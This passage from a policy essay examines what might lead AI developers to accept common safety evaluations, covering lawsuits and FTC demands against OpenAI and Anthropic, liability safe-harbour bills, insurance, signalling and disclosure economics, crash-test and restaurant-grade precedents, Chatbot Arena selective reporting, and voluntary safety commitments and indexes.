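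Florida followed in June with a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That month, other state attorneys general were demanding the company's internal documents (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints that eight more states filed against OpenAI on October 14. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They cite whistleblowers, insufficient testing between releases, and OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa included a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A company that admits to an accident during a test can therefore face a claim about the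 test itself.

Plaintiffs can cite internal warnings that did not come from formal tests. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Lehane, had overruled recommendations to alert the police about the suspect. OpenAI denies the allegation (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

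These are all allegations, and most of the evidence about testing came from public documents, journalists and former employees. Refusing a common test would not have kept any of that evidence out of court. Discovery could produce much more, and it would cover OpenAI's internal tests as well as any that outsiders ran.

### The social-media cases

A social-media company's research has already been used against it in court. In a filing made public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta alleged that the company had dropped a 2020 study, known as Project Mercury, after getting unwelcome results. People who gave up Facebook for a week had reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by state attorneys general, and Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the states' suits against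 OpenAI.

Such cases can lead companies to do less research. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected the accusation. If the accusation is true, it illustrates the risk in the worked example, where a company is better off not finding a problem it doubts it can fix.

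The parallel with a common evaluation isn't exact, though. Meta ran its own studies and could decide whether anyone else saw them, so plaintiffs could accuse it of hiding the results. They would find it harder to accuse a developer of concealment if its scores appeared in a public table, but they could still argue that it knew about the problems the tests had found.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

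The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that often comes before litigation. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

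With both sets of documents, FTC staff can compare what a company told customers with what it knew. This makes publishing a safety grade riskier. If a developer advertises a good result on a common test while its internal tests show serious problems, the advertisement may be deceptive even if the grade is accurate. A developer that makes no safety claims has less to defend, but few can realistically stay silent about safety.

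Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

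The FTC also plans to send demands to "third party AI organizations", which Curi's source did not name. If these organizations include testing bodies, a developer can't keep a bad result from the government by leaving the report with the tester.

### Proposed safe harbours

Legislators could change these incentives by rewarding companies that agree to testing. In 2025, OpenAI asked the US federal government for liability protection on roughly those terms. The best-known bills differ in what a developer would have to do and what it would get in return.

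| Bill | What the developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Get a certificate from a private body that the state has approved | A presumption that it took reasonable care, in suits over injury or property damage | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Publish documents describing the model and the instructions that govern it | Immunity from some suits over errors when professionals, such as doctors, use the model | Did not pass in 2025 |
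| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or qualify through a European or federal route | No liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Sent to a Senate committee in February 2026 |

SB 813 would have done the most to promote outside testing, but several private certifiers could have competed for business, and developers might have picked the most lenient one. The RISE Act would have rewarded disclosure, but a company could have disclosed a lot without letting any outsider run a test.

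SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have given the broadest protection. It defines a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer's protocol would have to describe "whether and how" it uses third parties to assess risk, so the developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses none.

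A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. The agreement must allow the government to release information about evaluations of models already on the market. Five developers have testing agreements with the US centre, so they might already be close to qualifying. A developer that qualified this way would be protected from a negligence claim even if its model did badly in the tests, although a plaintiff might use the bad result to argue that the company had been reckless. PPC Land quotes Elena Gurevich, a lawyer who works on AI, objecting that the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals".

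The bill made little progress in the months after its introduction. It went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on February 18, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

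OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, but in May it told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)). It said it had backed the bill to encourage consistent national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval. Both companies endorsed SB 315, the audit law that the governor signed on July 6 (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)).

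Brundage and colleagues are wary of broad shields. They think the case for one is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the developer could not have prevented even with the best available practices. They also think that giving companies a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. That seems right, because a developer with a safe harbour has little legal reason to do more than meet its conditions. The quality of the test therefore matters far more than it does when the result is just one piece of evidence.

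Testers may need legal protection more than developers do. An auditor's fees are small compared with the damages an AI company might face, and a developer whose share price fell because of an honest report could sue the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest models, which most need checking. They suggest a narrow safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice, written so that victims always have someone to sue.

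### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or medically recognised psychological harm will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

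Evidence of care helps a company less under this rule, because a careful company can still sell a defective product. A good test result helps if it shows that the product was safe. The directive also makes it harder for a company to benefit from withholding evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protections for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

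Companies can generally still escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A company can't rely on its own ignorance, because the defence depends on the knowledge available in the world. If a published common test would have revealed the defect, the defence becomes very hard to sustain, even for a developer that never took the test.

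### What insurers could require

An insurer that pays for a developer's lawsuits has its own reason to want tests. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, says the insurer could cover only developers that meet a safety standard, charge safer customers less, inspect them, and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the contract. Cyber insurers already do much of this. They commonly require controls such as multi-factor authentication, where a password alone isn't enough to log in, and some continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses.

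Suppose an insurer thinks an untested model has a 3% chance each year of causing a $100 million claim, and a tested one has a 2% chance. Before adding its own costs and profit, it would charge $3 million a year to insure the untested model and $2 million to insure the tested one. A developer would have its model tested if that cost less than $1 million a year. To set these prices fairly, the insurer needs results it can compare across customers, which is a good reason for it to ask for a common protocol.

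For now, insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI risks than measuring them. Trout reports that some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, while start-ups offer specialised cover. OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much insurance as they need, because insurers are reluctant to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues add that exclusions often need a regulator's approval, which leaves some customers unsure what their policies cover. Clear exclusions might encourage testing, since a business that knows it is uninsured has a stronger reason to choose an audited model.

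The usual objection is that insurers have no record of past losses to base a price on. Trout replies that every new risk starts this way, and that testing an AI system for weaknesses is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. By the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report of the period had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

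This is a good reply but only a partial answer to the objection. A test measures how often a model misbehaves under test conditions, but an insurer also needs to know how often misbehaviour leads to a claim and how large the claim will be. Reactors also changed slowly, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Trout accepts that the speed of change is a serious problem and thinks insurers will need to keep testing throughout the life of a policy. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose article Trout is answering, doubt that liability insurers' pricing will make AI companies safer.

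Insurers also have the least influence over the companies that matter most here. Google and Microsoft insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outside insurer can demand a test in return for cover. And a developer bankrupted by a disaster would never pay the full damages, so it has less reason to insure against one. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of building frontier models.

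Trout's solution is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, like the one nuclear operators have. AI companies would cover one another's catastrophic losses and pay premiums based on how risky each company was. Members would want a common test because each would be paying for the others' mistakes and would need to know how likely those were. They would also have to let an organisation partly owned by their competitors compare them with one another.

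## Test results as a signal to business customers

Business customers, like insurers, want to know how risky a model is before they sign a contract. A bank choosing an AI system to answer customers' questions can try one for a month and learn how well it writes, how fast it replies and what it costs. The trial probably won't show how often the model would give an account number to a skilled attacker, because the bank's staff may never try the right attack. Developers can promise excellent security whether they spent a year working on this weakness or ignored it.

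When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, all of them sell at the same price, as Grossman (1981) explains in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Economists call this the lemons problem. A careful developer then can't charge for its extra work and may stop doing it.

### What makes a test a signal

A signal is an action that shows a company's hidden quality because it takes more money or effort for a low-quality company than for a high-quality one. Spence (1973) developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling*, using education as the example. A less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive one is worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. The less productive worker spends 1 in money and effort on each unit of education, while the more productive worker spends only 0.5.

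Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, so that worker takes the lower wage instead. The more productive worker gets the education because it leaves 1.25, which is more than the lower wage. The employer can now tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work, because both workers would meet a lower one and neither would meet a higher one.

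A safety test can fail as a signal by being so easy that every developer passes or so hard that none tries. It is a good signal if a careless developer would have to spend far more than a careful one to do well. Customers learn very little from a developer paying a $100,000 audit fee, since any large company can afford that.

Signalling can also leave the productive workers worse off. If half the workers are productive and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When the productive workers signal, they keep only 1.25. A careful developer might likewise prefer a market without published tests, as long as customers think well of the whole industry. The public has less reason to prefer that, because a safety test can lead developers to fix problems.

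### Why silence should unravel

A published score can also work as plain disclosure, without being expensive for anyone. Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller is not allowed to lie but can say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. The seller knows this and so states the true number. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

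Suppose five AI developers know that they would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a common safety test, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume that each would score the average, 60.

| Scores of the silent developers | What customers assume about them | Next to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 |
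| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Each time a developer publishes its results, customers lower their estimate of those that haven't, which gives the best remaining developer a reason to publish too. Eventually only the worst developer hasn't published, and everyone can work out its score. If this happened in practice, developers would accept common evaluations without being forced or persuaded, as long as customers trusted the test.

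### Why it stops early

The argument holds only if customers assume the worst of silence, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information before another player acted. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. The informed players expected this, and how much they withheld depended closely on how gullible they thought the others were.

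A bad developer can gain from hiding its score even if only some customers are trusting. In the example, suppose half of them assume that a silent developer is average and would score 60, while the other half reason correctly. Once only the developers with 20 and 40 are silent, the trusting half expect 60 and the sceptical half expect 30, so a silent developer is paid as if it had scored 45. The developer with 40 therefore does better by staying silent, and the one with 20 is paid as if it had scored more than twice as much.

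A large bank may be more sceptical than a player in an experiment, since it employs people to check suppliers' claims. But it might choose an AI supplier only every year or two and never find out how the rejected ones would have performed. It would then get little of the feedback that seems to teach people to be sceptical.

Grossman's result also depends on claims being free to check and on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Customers can't easily tell a developer that has never taken a test from one that is hiding a bad score. Publishing may hurt a developer if rivals learn something from the score. If that harm is as bad as losing 15 points, the developer that scored 40 stays silent even when every customer is sceptical. AI developers can also choose from dozens of benchmarks, so a customer who sees five good scores may not notice that a sixth is missing.

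Grossman suggests a warranty when quality is too hard to describe or verify. A car buyer can't inspect every weld but can easily tell when the car breaks down, so a maker confident in its welding can promise to pay for repairs. Similarly, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. An indemnity may be enough for a customer who mainly fears a copyright claim. It is less useful when the harm depends on how the customer uses the model, because Grossman's argument assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality.

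### Euro NCAP

European car crash ratings are probably the best example of comparable safety scores that changed what companies sold. Before 1997, the law required new cars to pass basic crash tests, but nobody published the results, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Every new car on sale had passed, so buyers could not use the tests to choose between them. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) then crashed seven popular small cars in the same way and rated each out of four stars for how well it protected adults.

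| Car | Stars out of four, first round in 1997 |
|---|---|
| Ford Fiesta, Volkswagen Polo | 3 |
| Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa, Renault Clio | 2 |
| Rover 100 | 1 |

Rover 100 sales collapsed, and the company withdrew the car about six months later (evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*). The four cars with two stars stayed on the market. Being visibly the worst seems to have hurt much more than being mediocre, although the Rover's old design probably contributed.

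Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's tests and said that nobody could build a four-star car. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months after the first results, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn it in June 2001. Some then doubted that a small car could earn five stars, until the Renault Modus did in November 2004, according to the European Commission. By 2008, five-star cars made up 53% of new sales in the EU and four-star cars 31%, while two-star cars had fallen to 1%, according to the European Transport Safety Council.

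It is harder to say how many lives the star ratings have saved. The AA puts the figure at more than 78,000, but it helped to found the programme. *Safe passenger cars*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports fewer fatal and severe injuries in cars with more stars but says the net effect is hard to quantify, partly because all cars have become safer over the same decades.

Some car buyers don't want to pay for a fifth safety star. A Euro NCAP official told Smy (*Safety tech not making new cars too expensive says Euro NCAP*) that the Dacia brand clearly doesn't aim for five stars because it wants to stay at the cheap end of the market. Dacia's customers can still see from the rating what they are giving up.

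Euro NCAP's founders included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments and motoring organisations, and they did not need the carmakers' permission. Its members choose and pay for many of the cars it tests, though a manufacturer can also sponsor one (Capital One's *What Is Euro NCAP*). A carmaker therefore could not keep its bestseller out of the results by refusing to cooperate. The Courier reported that nine out of ten cars sold in Europe had a rating by 2017. The ratings last six years, which would be far too long for a chatbot that its developer can change overnight.

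### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County provides a closer test of the unravelling argument, because for a while some restaurants there could choose whether to show their grades. Health inspectors had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, inspectors began giving each restaurant a standard card with a letter grade.

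*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspections, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the introduction of the cards. It found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. This effect was modest compared with what happened to the Rover 100, but restaurants responded to it.

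Some cities in the county took months to make posting compulsory. Until then, inspectors issued the card and each restaurant decided whether to display it. Hygiene improved nearly as much in these cities as where posting was compulsory, as the unravelling argument predicts. But the restaurants could see that a mandate was probably coming, and Jin and Leslie warn that this may explain their behaviour. By the end of 1998, about 80% of the restaurants in the sample were in cities that had adopted the rule.

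The study's most famous finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected 26 years of hospital data, compared with five in the original study. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions were already falling from an unusual peak. They also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect".

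In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the fall was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison seems fairer, given where the outbreak was. The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. After the city introduced letter grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018).

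Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers rewarded good grades still stands. But the grades themselves may not have been reliable. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, notes grade inflation in San Diego, inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York and some evidence that inspectors grow more lenient over time. Customers can't tell whether a restaurant earned the extra 5% in revenue by cleaning its kitchen or by getting an easier inspector.

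### Certificates, pass marks and scores

Business customers already ask AI companies for proof that someone has checked them, and they usually get a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses risks and has put someone in charge of them. A SOC 2 report, issued by an accounting firm, covers a company's controls over matters such as data security. A company can satisfy both without showing how often its model gives dangerous answers.

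AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It is a standard for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. It combines a review of safeguards with technical testing by outsiders, and a product either meets the standard or doesn't. Trout's employer, the AI Underwriting Company, created it. As an insurer, the company wants informative tests, but it may also want many customers to pass.

| | What outsiders check | Can a buyer rank two companies that have it? |
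|---|---|---|
| Management certificate (ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2) | How the company runs its processes | No |
| Pass mark (AIUC-1) | Safeguards and the product's behaviour | No |
| Comparable score | The product's behaviour under a common protocol | Yes |

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft have obtained one for some of their AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers SOC 2 reports. Early holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, so for now the certificate is more informative about products of this kind than about frontier models.

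A certificate may be all a purchasing department needs. The manager who picks a certified supplier can defend the decision if something goes wrong, and doesn't need to know whether a score of 80 is good. Suppose that in the earlier example an independent body certifies every developer that would score at least 60, and banks require only the certificate. Developers with 60, 80 and 100 are then equally acceptable to the banks. The developer with 60 would much prefer that customers not ask for scores, and the one with 100 gains nothing by publishing its score unless some customers will pay more for a higher one.

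Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much an auditor was able to verify. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The levels would be a real improvement, but a purchasing manager could easily misread them, because they describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the model is. An auditor could conclude with a very high level of assurance that a model is mediocre.

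A ranking can be added to a pass-fail test, as Euro NCAP did with Europe's legal crash tests. But governments and consumer groups pushed for the ranking, while the carmakers that had already passed the legal tests fought it.

### What AI buyers pay for

Tomei and colleagues give a formula for how a cautious business values an uncertain investment:

*risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × uncertainty)*

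Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to save it $10 million, with an uncertainty (the standard deviation of the return) of $4 million, and a common test would cut that uncertainty to $2 million. If the hospital's risk aversion is 1, it subtracts the full uncertainty from the expected saving, so the system is worth $6 million untested and $8 million tested. The hospital would therefore pay up to $2 million more for the tested system. A start-up that expects the same saving but has a risk aversion of 0.2 subtracts only a fifth of the uncertainty, so it values the untested system at $9.2 million and the tested one at $9.6 million. If the tested system costs $1 million more, the hospital will buy it and the start-up will buy the untested one.

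Tomei and colleagues add that businesses are more willing to take risks when a technology is fashionable. If so, demand for tests should be weakest during a boom, when developers are winning most of their customers.

Most surveys of business AI purchasing come from companies that sell AI, invest in it or give paid advice about it, so they are weak evidence of which kind of buyer is more common. The US Census Bureau has no such stake, but its regular business survey mainly covers whether firms use AI, not how they choose a supplier. Managers will also say in almost any survey that safety matters to them, because saying so commits them to nothing. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage suggests that large companies might require audits before buying AI for critical business processes, which is plausible but still a prediction.

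Companies' actual purchases are better evidence, and some of them weaken the case that test results influence customers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the job. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record, gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The lack of a prominent safety grade evidently did not deter these customers.

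The chairs consider the trend a security risk and had reason to emphasise it, so their report can't show how typical these companies are. A company that downloads a model can also test it privately, run it on its own servers and keep the same version indefinitely, so it relies less on the developer's claims than a customer of a closed model does. Even so, these purchases suggest that many businesses consider price and performance first. Banks and hospitals may choose differently, and a developer would most plausibly take a common test to satisfy customers like these.

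### Governments as customers

A government can require tests of the AI it buys without passing a law that binds the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public purchasing rules require audits, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract, though few large developers would want to lose the US government as a customer.

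Under an American programme called FedRAMP, a cloud service generally needs a security authorisation, based partly on an independent assessment, before federal agencies can use it. FedRAMP shows that purchasing rules can get very large companies to accept outside checks. A common AI evaluation required by buyers would probably also be a pass mark, since agencies don't use FedRAMP authorisation to rank cloud providers.

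The rules for language models have required less. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to obtain documents from vendors such as a model card (a summary of a model's design, uses and test results) and an acceptable-use policy. Developers write these documents themselves and choose which tests to include. The House chairs' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would exclude suppliers by origin, so it wouldn't give the remaining developers a reason to compare their models either.

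A purchasing rule designed to produce comparable results could require every bidder to take the same test and let the agency publish all the scores, including those of losing bidders. If the agency published only the winners' scores, the government would be creating another selective record.

### Choosing which score to publish

Many developers have joined a common ranking called Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The Arena mainly measures which answers people like, not safety, but journalists and AI companies watch it closely. So developers will accept comparison when a good position is valuable enough, though they will also try to control which results the public sees.

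In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large companies could enter several versions of a model in the Arena under false names, look at the scores and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option.

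To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 38-point lead wins about 55% of votes against the lower-scoring model. This small advantage can still move a company several places up the table.

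The gap between the identical copies is due to chance, so a developer that publishes only the higher score will tend to overstate its model's quality. The margins of error on those scores were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With two identical entries, the better score will on average be about 6 points too high. With 27 identical entries, it will be about 22 points too high. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but not the advantage of having found, out of 27 different versions, the one that Arena voters like best.

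Developers also collect data through their private entries in the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A customer who chose a model by its Arena rank might therefore be paying partly for skill specific to the Arena.

Most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticises and felt that the Arena had treated its models unfairly. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They mainly recommend banning companies from withdrawing scores, so that every version a company enters stays on the public record. They also recommend capping private entries, for example at three per company.

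The organisers rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that a company does not wrong its competitors by submitting more models than they do. In April 2025 they had already promised to tighten their policies, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the public release. Over the following months, the university project became a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The Arena can now afford better safeguards against selective reporting, but some of the companies these would restrain are also its customers.

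## Being believed in policy debates

Developers have to convince legislators as well as customers. When Anthropic proposed aviation-style government testing in June 2026, legislators had to judge whether the company was worried about safety or wanted a rule that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Legislators might be more sympathetic to a developer that outsiders already test.

The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a society's norms and beliefs. This differs from a good reputation with customers, since smokers may trust a cigarette brand's quality while legislators ignore its maker's views on health. Seeking legitimacy also differs from trying to avoid a law, because a developer that wants strict rules still needs legislators to take its advice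 on how to write them.

Legislators are the main audience, but they learn about AI companies partly from journalists, who decide whether to treat a safety announcement as news or as public relations. Employees matter because they can quit and publicly explain why. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, warning of risks. Investors probably care less about legitimacy for its own sake than about the lawsuits and lost sales that a scandal can cause.

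The argument that legitimacy could lead developers to accept common evaluations has three premises:

1. Outsiders notice which developers accept tests.
2. They trust those developers more.
3. That trust helps a developer get the policies it wants.

There is good evidence that outsiders notice, though mostly they notice failures. The evidence that they reward good behaviour is much thinner.

### The 2023 White House commitments

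Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to share information about risks, protect their models' files from theft, report publicly on safety and let outsiders try to make their models misbehave.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

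The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' files. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Another passage in the paper gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds.)

These scores measure what companies have shown, which may be less than what they have done. Most of the commitments did not require a company to publish evidence, and some security measures work better if companies don't disclose them. In other places the scoring was generous, and companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated ones.

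Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they signed testing agreements with the US testing centre. Accepting tests set them apart on this point from fourteen other companies that had made the same promise.

### The Seoul commitments

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

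When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the signatories had not met every part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Two of these, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the 16 original signatories, so ten of the 16 had published a policy, some of them late. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute.

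A company can weaken its framework after publishing it. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly, so it is hard to say whether the companies broke their Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

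### Safety and transparency indexes

The finding about pause pledges comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered.

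FLI is not a neutral examiner, because a company can lose marks by disagreeing with it or ignoring it. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered FLI's survey. But there are 35 other indicators. The top grade was only a C+, so the results gave no company much to promote.

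The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics, has a narrower scope. It scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Changes in method explain some of the decline. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024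 but not in 2025.

| Company | 2023 commitments met, on public evidence | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | FLI grade, winter 2025 | FLI grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | First scored in 2025, at 14 out of 100 | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | −37 | Not graded | F |

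If bad grades hurt developers, low scorers should try to improve, and a few have. AI21 Labs rose from 25 on the transparency index in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even after its later retreat. Meta failed FLI's first index, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and rose to a D+ by 2026. FLI credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework. But Meta had stronger reasons than a grade to write one, because it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and European and American legal deadlines were approaching.

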